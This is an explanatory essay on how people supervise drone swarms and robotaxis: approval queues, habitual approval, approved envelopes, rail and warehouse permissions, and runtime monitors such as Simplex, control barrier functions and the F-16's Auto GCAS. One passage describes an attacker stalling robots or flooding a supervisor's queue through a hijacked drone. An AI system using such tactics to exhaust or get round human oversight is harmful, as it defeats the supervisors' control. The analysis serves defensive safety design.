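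The work became much harder when the commanders had to deal with vehicles individually. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when constantly having to give explicit orders. This commander once had to pick out simulated drones from a launch area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The longest overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. During most of it, the swarm had just 30 simulated vehicles, but the network was failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders. Faults and having to choose vehicles individually can evidently affect workload more than the size of the swarm does.

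These results may not apply to an ordinary supervisor. Both commanders had been on the project for four years, and other people watched for hazards, changed batteries and repaired the network. The researchers could not measure visual workload because an eye tracker would not fit with the virtual reality headset. They used an average from an existing model instead, which could hide overload in a job with so much watching.

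Other work also suggests that group commands make large swarms manageable. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the other main OFFSET team's software, which lets an operator draw a circle to order a scan of an area. The software divides the area into smaller regions and assigns drones to them, five by default. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier studies, found that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if people control the group rather than its individual members.

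Changes in the size of a swarm may make the supervisor's performance less predictable. Hunt and colleagues asked 34 people to watch seven-second clips of simulated drones and name the colour of the one that disappeared. Compared with when the number of drones stayed the same, people were less accurate when a clip had eight more drones than the previous one and more accurate when it had eight fewer. After a small decrease, accuracy hardly changed, but people tended to report a higher workload than if the swarm had been the smaller size all along. Spotting a missing drone is simpler than judging a request, so this is only indirect evidence about approval, but it suggests that the 12-second average could change when spare drones join the bridge inspection.

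### When every robot asks at once

The queue formula underestimates waits because it assumes that requests are independent. A gust can hit several drones together, and a maintenance crew can walk into an area that many of them need to cross. If all twenty drones request approval at once, the average wait is 126 seconds and the last drone waits four minutes, even if the average rate of requests is low.

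Waymo had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests and then a backlog. Some of the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over.

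The confirmation rules dated from Waymo's early deployment, and the company said they had worked during smaller outages. It responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce requests in the next outage, though another widespread problem could cause a similar backlog.

Waymo has not said how many requests its cars made or how long they waited for answers, so outsiders cannot compare the backlog with the queue formula. It did confirm that the delays made the traffic worse. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The engineer Missy Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed that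 remote assistance needs regulation.

The order of the answers can also matter. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Letting a blocked car go first would achieve nothing. A first-come, first-served queue would have the same problem on the bridge if drone 3 could not move until drone 4 had left.

Two months later, Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Sharing requests among all the agents works well when cars need help at different times. But if 700 cars requested help at once and each answer took ten seconds, the last car would wait 100 seconds for its answer, even if all 70 agents were free and qualified to help.

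Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven companies that answered Markey's questions about remote assistance disclosed how often people step in, so the normal rate of requests isn't public either. Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit. Its cars drive over four million miles a week, so 70 agents working without a break would have less than 11 seconds combined for each mile. If an answer takes ten seconds, they can provide about one per mile at most. The true rate is probably much lower, since agents have other tasks and Waymo needs spare capacity for busy periods.

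Waymo's system is also less strict than an approval gate. According to Waymo's letter, its cars keep control while they wait and resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before an agent answers. The company says the requests are not meant to help the cars avoid collisions in real time. If requests from these cars could still build up into a harmful backlog, robots that had to wait for every answer would probably do worse.

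### Approval by habit

A supervisor can clear a queue quickly by approving requests without examining them. If she spends three seconds on each request instead of 12, she is busy only 20% of the time and the average answer takes less than four seconds. This would look like a large improvement to a manager who checked only response times.

An operator doesn't have to be lazy to start approving every request. If one request in 500 is dangerous, and twenty drones make 1,920 requests in an eight-hour shift, about four of those requests are dangerous. Somebody who approves them all is right 99.8% of the time and gets very little practice at saying no. When people accept a computer's suggestion in place of their own judgement, psychologists call it automation bias.

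There is little direct evidence on how carefully people review robots' requests for approval. Neither SINT Labs nor Helixar Labs appears to have published a trial that measured it. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of groups of software agents, but they don't measure it. It is reasonable to expect habitual approval on the bridge, but nobody yet knows how common it would be.

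A high approval rate would not settle the question, since most of the requests may deserve approval. A better test would be to add fake requests that the supervisor ought to refuse, much as airport security systems add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If she refused 59 in a row, the company could be 95% confident that she would catch at least 95% of similar requests. One fake request every eight minutes would be enough to run this test in a single shift. Under the original queue assumptions, the extra work would raise the average time to an answer from 60 seconds to about 69 seconds.

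Waymo said in its letter to Markey that it measures both how long agents take and whether they are correct, and that team leaders review a sample of cases. An agent who makes a mistake has to retrain before returning to live work. Waymo has not published the error rates. A supervisor of drones would need similar checks.

Asking a second person to approve dangerous actions helps only if that person examines the request separately. If each supervisor misses 20% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if the second trusts the first, the pair will still miss 20%. The second approval also adds to the queue.

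The robot may also rely too much on the person. Every company that answered Senator Markey's office (2026) claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant, but the office said a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo vehicle cast doubt on this claim. The same could happen on the bridge if the supervisor assumes the drone has checked for cables while the drone treats her approval as a sign that the way is clear.

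### Stalling a robot by not answering

Helixar Labs warn that when a robot must wait for approval, a malicious or malfunctioning principal could also stall it indefinitely by withholding confirmation. They address this with a time limit in HDP-P. Aurora's driverless trucks follow a similar rule. If nobody responds to a request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

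A time limit prevents an indefinite wait, but it still lets the attacker interrupt the work, and it can cause interruptions even without an attack. With twenty drones and an average answer time of 60 seconds, about 37% of answers take longer than a minute. A one-minute limit would therefore turn many ordinary delays into safe stops, although removing expired requests would shorten the queue for the others. Hovering is only a temporary solution because batteries run out, and those of the small drones in the OFFSET exercise lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

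An attacker can use up all the supervisor's spare capacity without controlling her account. Twenty drones normally send four requests a minute and she can answer five, so a single hijacked drone that sends one extra request a minute is enough. The attacker could also provoke genuine requests, for example by placing an obstacle where several drones need to pass.

SINT limits requests under each token, but like a separate speed limit for each drone, this doesn't limit the swarm as a whole. If each of the twenty drones may send one request a minute, together they can send twenty. To keep the total below five a minute, each drone would have to send fewer than one every four minutes. That limit is barely above the normal rate of one every five minutes and leaves almost no room for an emergency. A separate allowance for each drone and a small reserve for urgent requests would at least prevent one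 hijacked drone from filling the whole queue.

Helixar Labs also requires emergency stops to work independently of the authorization system. Otherwise, an attacker who blocked the approval queue might also prevent the supervisor from stopping a drone already moving.

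## Can a person approve limits in advance instead of each action?

The supervisor can decide before the flight where the drone may swerve, since she can't approve a swerve in time. An approved envelope is a set of limits on place, speed, time and task that a person approves in advance. The robot needs no further approval to act within those limits. For example, she might let drone 4 photograph the north tower until 10:00, at up to 10 m/s, inside a box she has drawn on a map. She can take ten minutes over this decision and ask the maintenance crew about their plans first.

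After that, the drone's software makes the fast decisions. The limits mean something only if the drone can always stop before it crosses them.

### Stopping before the edge

Suppose a drone is flying towards the edge of its box at speed *v*. During the delay τ before its brakes take effect, it covers *vτ*. If it then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it takes *v/a* seconds to stop at an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/2*a*. With a safety margin *m*,

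stopping distance = vτ + v²/2a + m

The same formula gives the 0.95 m of clear floor that the warehouse robot needed. A drone flying at 10 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s travels 2 m before it starts braking, then 10 m while braking at 5 m/s². Adding a 3 m margin gives 15 m, so the drone may fly towards the edge at full speed only while it is at least 15 m away. If it had to wait five seconds for a person to order the stop, it would need 63 m.

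Solving the formula for *v* gives the highest safe speed at a distance *d* from the edge:

v = √(a²τ² + 2a(d − m)) − aτ

| Distance to the edge | Highest speed towards it |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 m/s |
| 10 m | 7.4 m/s |
| 5 m | 3.6 m/s |
| 4 m | 2.3 m/s |
| 3 m | 0 |

A drone must therefore fly slowly in a narrow box. In a strip 10 m wide, a drone on the centre line may move sideways at no more than 3.6 m/s.

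Carmakers use the same principle. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* starts with the example of a vehicle driving towards a wall. The vehicle must begin its safety procedure "before it is too late".

The formula assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed during the delay. If it is still accelerating at 5 m/s², it covers 2.1 m in that time, reaches 11 m/s, and then needs 12.1 m to brake. The total with the margin is 17.2 m, so a drone that began to stop 15 m from the edge would use up most of its margin.

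Unlike the edge of a box, people also move. A worker walking towards the drone at 1.5 m/s covers 3.3 m in the 2.2 seconds it takes to stop, which is more than the whole margin. To keep 3 m between them, the drone has to start braking when the worker is 18.3 m away.

The time limit needs a similar rule, because a drone needs time to fly back and land. If the limit is 10:00 and the drone is 600 m from its base, flies home at 10 m/s and takes 30 seconds to land, it has to start back by 9:58:30.

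### Permission to reach a point on the track

A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop, often farther than its driver can see, so someone else has to establish that the track ahead is clear. European signalling does this with a movement authority. *Movement authority*, a glossary entry from the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), defines the term as permission to run to a specific location "within the constraints of the infrastructure". The train needs a separate instruction to go past that location, according to ERA's *Authorisation for ERTMS train movement*.

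The train's own computer enforces the limit. It works out how fast the train may go at each point and still stop in time, and it brakes if the driver exceeds that speed. openETCS's *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools* lists one curve for emergency braking and another for the computer's intervention. The computer has to intervene before the train reaches the emergency braking curve because the brakes take time to act. This delay adds to the train's stopping distance, just as *vτ* adds to the drone's.

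Europe's Rail's *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026), a draft design for the next generation of this signalling, separates reserving a stretch of track for a train from sending that train the message that it may go. Robot schemes tend to merge these two steps. If the message can't get through, the reservation stays in place and the system cannot give the stretch to another train. Reserved stretches may never overlap, even for trains going the same way. Each stretch has a "risk buffer" beyond its end in case the train fails to stop in time. The buffer's length can depend on speed, gradient, how well the wheels grip the rails and how accurately the train measures its speed.

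Europe's Rail also treats track as occupied until it is proven clear. When a train disconnects, the system marks a stretch of track as long as the train. The marked stretch may then grow until it reaches a section known to be clear or the next train whose position is known. The designers still have to analyse how it should grow, particularly for runaway vehicles.

A drone flying at 10 m/s could be anywhere within 600 m a minute after losing contact. But if its onboard software keeps it inside an approved box, the supervisor knows the limits of where it can be, and the other drones only have to stay out of that box until it lands. She still can't withdraw its permission while it is out of contact.

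### Warehouse floors and shared airspace

VDA 5050 is an interface, published by German industry associations, that lets one central controller direct driverless vehicles from different manufacturers. The controller sends each vehicle a route made of points and the stretches between them, each marked as released or not. The vehicle may drive the released part, which the standard calls the base. The rest, called the horizon, shows where the vehicle will probably go next, but the vehicle is not yet allowed to enter it. The vehicle stops at the end of the base and waits if the controller has not released more of the route.

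The controller can revise the horizon at any time, but it can't rewrite the base with an updated order. To take back released track, it has to cancel the order. A vehicle can therefore plan its braking on the assumption that an update won't move the end of the base closer.

Drone traffic management reserves volumes of airspace instead of tracks. Under ASTM F3548, a standard for the companies that coordinate drone flights, each planned flight consists of one or more volumes with a start and an end time. A shared register records which companies have flights in an area. To book a volume, a company must prove to the register that it has the current version of every other flight plan nearby. If one of those plans has changed since the company last checked, the register rejects the booking and the company must check again. This prevents two companies from booking the same airspace at the same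 time without knowing about each other. A drone that leaves its volume counts as nonconforming. If it can't get back, its company must publish where it might go.

Trains, warehouse vehicles and drones can use these methods because much of the hard work happens beforehand. A train can't leave its track, so a permission needs little more than a start and an end along a known line. A warehouse operator surveys the floor, and a single controller decides which vehicle goes where. Drones have no fixed routes, so their booking system depends on every operator using the same register, which won't include birds or unregistered drones. The inspection company at the bridge could draw its own map and run its own register, but the map would be wrong as soon as somebody put up scaffolding.

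A person usually doesn't grant each extension in these systems either. In the European rail design, one piece of software compiles a request from the operating plan and another checks it against safety rules. This is partly because software responds faster. To fly through the end of its current box without slowing down, a drone needs the next permission before it gets within 15 m of the edge. It can ask 16 m ahead if software answers in 0.1 seconds, but it has to ask 615 m ahead if a supervisor takes a minute. Rail and warehouse practice therefore supports advance limits, but people mostly approve the plan and the rules rather than every box.

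### Limits that tighten with circumstances

Limits that are safe at 9:00 may not be safe at 9:30 if fog has come in or the crew has moved. One solution is to make the limits depend on conditions.

The speed table above already does this for fixed edges, and the same formula works for obstacles. A token could allow 10 m/s or the speed at which the drone can still stop before the nearest cable, whichever is lower. *SINT Protocol* instead requires a higher approval tier near a boundary, which may mean waiting for a person where the drone has the least room to wait. Lowering the speed seems better.

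People can tighten limits too. For dangers that no system can detect, Europe's Rail's *T64 Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) would let a signaller mark any area on the screen and reduce the permitted speed of every train in it with a single action. If the bridge supervisor saw the crew walk out beneath the north tower, she could draw a circle around the tower and slow every drone inside to 2 m/s, which would interrupt the work less than grounding them. *GAP* lists a "provisional block" among its forms of revocation, and something similar could close the air above the footpath without cancelling the rest of the permission.

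Shajari (2026) proposes a general version for software in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. A person sets a ceiling on what an agent may do. The system then works out how much authority the current evidence justifies, which can shrink or recover but never exceed the ceiling. In Shajari's example, a trading agent has permission to trade because somebody evaluated it in calm markets. If the market becomes chaotic, that evidence no longer applies, and the agent may have to accept smaller limits or ask for approval, even though neither the agent nor the policy has changed.

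Each change in authority gets a new number. If the system approves an order under number 41 and the number changes to 42 while the order is in a queue, the last check before the trade rejects it. Shajari tested this in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker and makes no claim about other domains.

A moving robot can't always comply with a new limit immediately. Software can reject an old order without consequence, but a drone flying at 10 m/s when its limit falls to 4 m/s is already breaking the new limit. It needs 1.4 seconds and about 10 m to comply. A new limit therefore has to give the drone enough time and distance to slow down or stop. This may be why VDA 5050 makes the released part of a route so hard to change.

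The software should be more cautious about raising a drone's speed limit than lowering it. If a sensor wrongly detects a person, the drone wastes time, but if it wrongly indicates that the person has left, the drone may speed up towards them. The software could lower the limit at the first sign of a person and restore it only after, say, 30 seconds without one. This would also stop the limit from changing repeatedly when somebody walks in and out of view.

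### Looking first, and reusing old answers

Sometimes the supervisor doesn't know enough to set sensible limits in advance. Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe this problem in software in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. An agent may discover what it needs only after it has started, so its first permission has to allow useful exploration while still limiting what can follow.

She could approve the bridge work in stages. On the first flight, the drones might stay 10 m from the structure, fly at 2 m/s and take pictures. After reviewing them, she could let the drones come within 3 m, and later let one press a probe against the steel. Each stage gives her better information for the next decision. But the map for the close flight comes from the drones' own cameras, so it won't show a thin cable they missed from 10 m. Even while exploring, a drone can fall or photograph people who never agreed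 to be photographed.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests a way to record such stages. Each robot skill has a description of the conditions it needs, its risk and whether it is reversible. The description also marks the skill as simulation-only, allowed on a real robot or subject to approval. An operator could move "press the probe against steel" from simulation to a real robot once it had worked often enough in simulation, and still require approval for each use.

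The supervisor may also want one answer to cover later, similar requests. Zhou and Zhang survey systems in which users state once whether the software should allow, ask about or refuse a kind of action. If the supervisor has let a drone pass under the deck at section 4, a similar drone could perhaps do the same at section 5 without new approval. The rule has to be narrow enough that the earlier answer still fits, so it might apply only to the same manoeuvre on the same day, in light wind and with nobody within 20 m.

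Reuse may save less of her time than it appears to. The simulated fleets of Qin and colleagues handled about 70% of increases in authority through advance approval. If reuse handled the same share at the bridge, the four requests a minute from twenty drones would fall to 1.2. At 12 seconds each, the average time to an answer would drop from 60 seconds to 16. But the remaining requests are likely to be the unusual ones. If those take 30 seconds each, the average rises to 75 seconds, longer than before. She would still do less work overall, and more of it would need a person.

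### Approving a goal for the whole swarm

A supervisor could also draw one box for all twenty drones and leave them to divide the work. The US military had to consider this approach when it tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones released from aircraft. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) recounts that the air force asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed because the drones chose their own paths as they flew, so the planners had to think in terms of a box instead. Fighter pilots already work this way on some missions, searching for targets inside an assigned area.

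A box limits where the swarm goes, but it doesn't limit how many drones can gather in one corner, which is the problem of shared totals again. It also doesn't specify the swarm's task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe several ways to do that. A person can choose from a library of programmed behaviours, give simple orders such as "go to this location and take some pictures", or state a broader intent. In their firefighting example, the intent includes "secure perimeter", and the robots have to work out what that means.

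A swarm told to secure a perimeter might misinterpret the order. To a fire chief, it could mean keeping bystanders back, watching for new flames, or both. A swarm that hovered at head height, evenly spaced around the building, would form a perimeter but might block the firefighters' way in. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the analyst Ilachinski on the difficulty of finding a language precise enough for the swarm to behave unambiguously and simple enough for an operator who isn't a programmer.

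In 2020, some people thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". Language models can now turn such an order into a detailed plan, and in research settings CommandSwarm uses a language model to translate instructions for a swarm. This makes the order easier to give, but the person who gave it may not have had that plan in mind.

It matters which version the person approves. In the scheme from Chepuri and Srivastava, the operator signs a structured mission that lists the permitted objects, regions and times, after seeing it in that form. The original sentence stays on file to help people understand the mission, but the structured version controls the robot. For the bridge, "inspect the cables and avoid the crew" might become "stay 3 m from cables, stay 10 m from people measured along the ground, and photograph 95% of each cable". A supervisor who reads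 this can object that the missing 5% might contain the crack.

In DARPA's CODE programme, the aircraft proposed actions, and the supervisor could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more information. This works well with a few aircraft, because the supervisor can see what is about to happen. CODE's project manager did not consider it a swarm. Nobody could usefully review twenty flight paths that change several times a second. A supervisor might do better reviewing a short list of consequences, such as the closest any drone will come to a person and the most drones that will ever be above the footpath. The drones could then change their paths freely as long as those figures held.

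### Too wide or too narrow

An envelope can be so broad that it permits dangerous actions. If the box covers the whole site until the end of the shift and the task is "inspection", the envelope allows a drone to fly low over the crew. One signature for an eight-hour shift covers about 2.9 million velocity commands for each drone, so a supervisor who signs it without looking can do more damage than one who approves a single request without looking.

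Smaller envelopes reduce this danger but bring the queue back. Suppose each of *N* drones needs a new envelope every *T* minutes, and checking one takes *c* minutes. Then

share of her time spent checking = Nc/T

With twenty drones, ten-minute envelopes and one minute per check, checking would take 200% of her time, so she would need a second supervisor and neither would have time to spare. With forty-minute envelopes, it would take half her time. If she checked more carefully, each approval would have to last longer to leave her the same free time. At three minutes per check, the envelopes would have to last two hours.

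Short expiry times are the usual answer to the objection that advance approval is a blank cheque, but the formula shows that renewing permissions more often takes more of the supervisor's time. SINT uses a long period when one software agent delegates to another, with a default of four hours in a later copy of *SINT Protocol*. At three minutes a check, that would take only a quarter of the supervisor's time. But a permission that she signed at 8:00, when the footpath was empty, would still be valid at 11:30, when the crew sat down there for lunch. Limits that tighten when a person appears are a better defence here than an expiry time, provided that the sensors detect the person.

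Setting the same limits for the whole swarm would cut the number of checks to one. This makes sense if the drones do similar work in similar conditions, but it rules out setting different limits for a drone over a river and a drone over a footpath.

### Acts that fit inside every limit

Some actions are wrong even when they stay within limits on location and force. A care robot might have permission to work around a hospital bed and to push with no more than 20 newtons. The patient has asked for help sitting up and a visitor standing beside the bed has not, but these limits would allow the robot to push either of them. The permission could name the patient, as Chepuri and Srivastava's missions name a package, but the robot would then have to recognize the right person and notice if the patient changed their mind. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a system with unbreakable signatures still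 fails if it selects the wrong object or confuses two rooms.

One of the bridge drones could be given shears to remove a disused cable that runs 10 cm from a live one, with both cables inside the box. The blades move slowly, use little force and close in a fifth of a second, so cutting the wrong cable breaks none of the limits. The stopping rule doesn't help either, because it keeps the drone from leaving the box and the harm happens inside.

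Industry already adds conditions beyond spatial limits. A hot-work permit, for example, lets somebody weld in one place for a limited time, and may require a colleague to watch for fire. The later README of *SINT Protocol* lists software tests for a shipyard welding robot that cover such permits, fume extraction and gas in confined spaces. These checks can show that welding is safe, but not that the robot has picked the right seam.

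For irreversible steps, it is better to exclude them from the envelope and ask for approval separately. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) lets office software act automatically only if somebody has already chosen a way to undo the act and undoing it would take less than five minutes. Everything else goes to a person. Under this test, the drone would have to ask before cutting a cable but not before flying over the footpath. The test therefore has the same weakness as the irreversibility classes from Helixar Labs, because it doesn't protect against accidents during normally reversible actions.

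A robot can ask for approval of a single action if it can wait for the answer. The drone could grip the cable without cutting, settle its weight on the bridge and send the supervisor a photograph, which would give her time to check the drawings. Her approval should cover this cut and no other. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a gate that enforces this kind of limit for software agents by comparing a signed approval with the outgoing request and letting the agent use the approval only once. The drone would also have to confirm that it was still holding the cable shown in the photograph, because if it slipped 10 cm during the wait, a genuine approval would apply to the wrong cable.

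If a gust forces the drone to either hit a cable or leave its box, there is no time to ask the supervisor, so she can help only if she has already decided which way it should go. She could approve an escape zone over the river, which the drone may enter only to avoid a collision and must leave as soon as it can. The other drones would have to stay out of the zone, so that airspace would usually be empty.

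Before signing any of this, she could watch the swarm fly the mission in simulation. SINT's industrial demonstrations include a simulation step before any command reaches the software for a real machine. Simulation is good at revealing limits that are wider than the job requires. If the drones complete a thousand simulated inspections in varied wind without ever using the air above the footpath, she can remove it from the box with little effect on the mission. If they use it constantly, she learns that approving "inspect the bridge" means approving regular flights above the footpath. However, the simulation will omit any cable that is missing from the map, and it will show the crew eating lunch only in places the programmer anticipated.

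## Can software approve or veto actions inside the control loop?

An approved envelope protects people only if something on the drone enforces it, and a human supervisor can't do that a hundred times a second. Control engineers have spent decades developing software that can, an approach they call runtime assurance. A monitor checks the main controller's commands while the robot is operating and overrides any that would lead to danger. Some monitors replace the whole command with a prepared manoeuvre, while others change it just enough to make it safe.

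### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture pairs two controllers. One performs well but, like most AI models, has no proof of safety. The other is simple enough to verify and does one thing reliably, such as braking. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

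*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. On each cycle, the monitor predicts where the proposed command would put the robot one step later. If the backup controller could still keep the robot safe from there, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose a bridge drone is flying towards a pier at 10 m/s and needs 15 m to stop, including its margin. When it is 15.05 m away, the AI model outputs a command to keep going. Another hundredth of a second at that speed would bring the drone to 14.95 m, too close to stop with the full margin, so the backup brakes the drone now.

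Engineers can work out in advance the safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which the backup still works. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre on every cycle. The simulated path has to end in a state the robot can safely stay in, such as parked for a car, or circling at a safe height for a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they replace the AI model. Under HDP-P, a new model would need a new token, but the drone could keep the same monitor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to systems with deep-learning components in two use cases.

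The hard part is deciding when to switch. If the monitor hands back control as soon as the drone is safe, the AI model may accelerate and trigger the brakes again, many times a second. Engineers can prevent this by latching the backup, which means keeping it in control until a release condition is met, such as a person checking the drone.

Verifying the backup can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that software can check the backup's plans during operation instead. The paper proves that the architecture is safe and applies it, in case studies rather than flight tests, to coordinating several robots and to groups of F-16s steered by neural networks. The networks occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

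### Changing a command as little as possible

A control barrier function gives the robot a safety score, *h*, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The score may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero:

ḣ(s, a) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0

Here, *s* is the robot's state, *a* is the command, and ḣ is how fast *h* would change under that command. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and increases as *h* increases. The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant. At the edge of the safe region, where *h* is zero, the command must not make *h* fall.

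*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) turned this condition into a calculation that a controller can repeat every cycle. In the usual safety filter, the computer considers the commands that satisfy the inequality and finds the one closest to the requested command. If the requested command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

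Suppose the drone must stay 3 m from a pier that is *d* metres away. Then *h* = *d* − 3, and *h* falls at the drone's speed *v* towards the pier. With γ = 0.5 per second, the inequality becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d − 3)

The drone may approach the pier at up to 10 m/s when it is 23 m away, 5 m/s at 13 m and 1 m/s at 5 m. Suppose it is 13 m away and the AI model requests 6 m/s towards the pier and 8 m/s alongside it. The filter cuts the speed towards the pier to 5 m/s and doesn't change the speed alongside it. A Simplex monitor would pass the whole command unchanged until the last safe moment and then brake hard.

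The choice of γ depends on how hard the drone can brake. With γ = 0.5, a drone that follows this limit slows down at 0.5*v*, which is 5 m/s² at full speed, the most its brakes can manage. With γ = 1, it could fly at 10 m/s until it was 13 m away, but it would then have to brake at 10 m/s², so no available command would satisfy the inequality. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for this kind of conflict between safety and the limits of the motors.

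A more elaborate score can include the drone's braking distance:

h = d − 3 − v²/2a

where *a* is now the braking rate. Ignoring delays, this lets the drone fly at full speed until it is 13 m away and then brake at 5 m/s². The extra speed leaves less room for error if the brakes are weaker than expected.

### Keeping twenty drones apart

With many robots, each pair gets its own score:

hᵢⱼ = (distance between drones i and j) − D

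If *D* is 3 m and γ is still 0.5, two drones 13 m apart may close the gap at no more than 5 m/s. If each flies towards the other at no more than 2.5 m/s, they stay within that limit, and neither needs clearance from the other before moving. Hobbs and colleagues list the Robotarium, a testbed for remote robot swarm experiments, among the systems with this kind of filter.

But splitting the allowance works only if both robots follow the rule. If another company's drone approaches at 5 m/s without a filter, the bridge drone has to start backing away once they are less than 13 m apart. At 8 m, it has to retreat at 2.5 m/s, and in a dense swarm there may be another drone behind it.

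The filter can also keep robots safe but prevent them from finishing their task. If two drones meet head-on and each has to get past the other, both may slow down and hover until their batteries run low. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as limit cycles, in which a robot repeats the same loop. Something above the filter has to detect the deadlock and send one drone around the other.

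Engineers could even write the energy ceiling as a score, 1,000 J minus the swarm's total energy. But each drone would need that total to calculate the score, so late messages would again be a problem.

The two methods need different information:

| | Simplex | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | A backup controller and a rule for switching to it | A safety score for each danger |
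| About the robot | How it will move during the whole backup manoeuvre | How each command changes the score, and how hard the robot can brake or turn |
| About the surroundings | Whether the backup path is clear and ends somewhere safe | The position of everything the robot has to avoid, and its speed if it moves |

Neither method can avoid a cable that the sensors miss. Predictions about moving objects can also easily be wrong. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* assumes that another vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time, but a worker on a footpath may turn around. According to Or, a barrier function also does not establish whether the position estimate is valid or whether site policy permits the action. The supervisor's envelope has to supply that permission, and software can then enforce the parts of the envelope that someone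 has expressed as numbers.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The strongest evidence that software can intervene safely at this speed comes from a fighter aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw this from another aircraft and ordered him by radio three times to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the F-16 level and pulled it up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

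The instructor noticed the danger, understood it and had a working radio, but he couldn't fly the other aircraft. A supervisor whose only control over a drone was an approval button would have the same problem.

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain, as Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. When that path, with a safety buffer, touches the ground, the system takes control. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

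Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots would soon have switched off a system that annoyed them, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough.

A 1995 study tested what pilots would tolerate by asking them to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers don't count a recovery as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet a second on average. At that rate, it would fall at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

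The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose smaller buffers, which give less protection, for low flying. The system does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Neither source is independent, because the laboratory helped develop the system and Lockheed Martin makes the F-16. But it is hard to explain how an unconscious pilot could survive a dive without the system.

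The record of losses is less clear. The laboratory says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% figure is a claim about the system's capability, not a count of actual results. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in late 2014, when the Air Force had only just started installing the system. The published counts of saves don't include a matching count of crashes by aircraft that had the system, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it has failed.

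### One clear criterion

Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than a monitor that judges a robot's task. Pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, whatever the mission. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and climbing nearly always avoids a collision. Designers can therefore test the system's decisions without knowing what the pilot is trying to do.

A bridge drone has no such simple rule. Under the deck, climbing may be the most dangerous move, and the map may omit scaffolding put up that morning. The drone also has to work a few metres from steel for most of its flight, so a large safety buffer would cause false alarms. A smaller buffer would reduce them but leave less time to recover.

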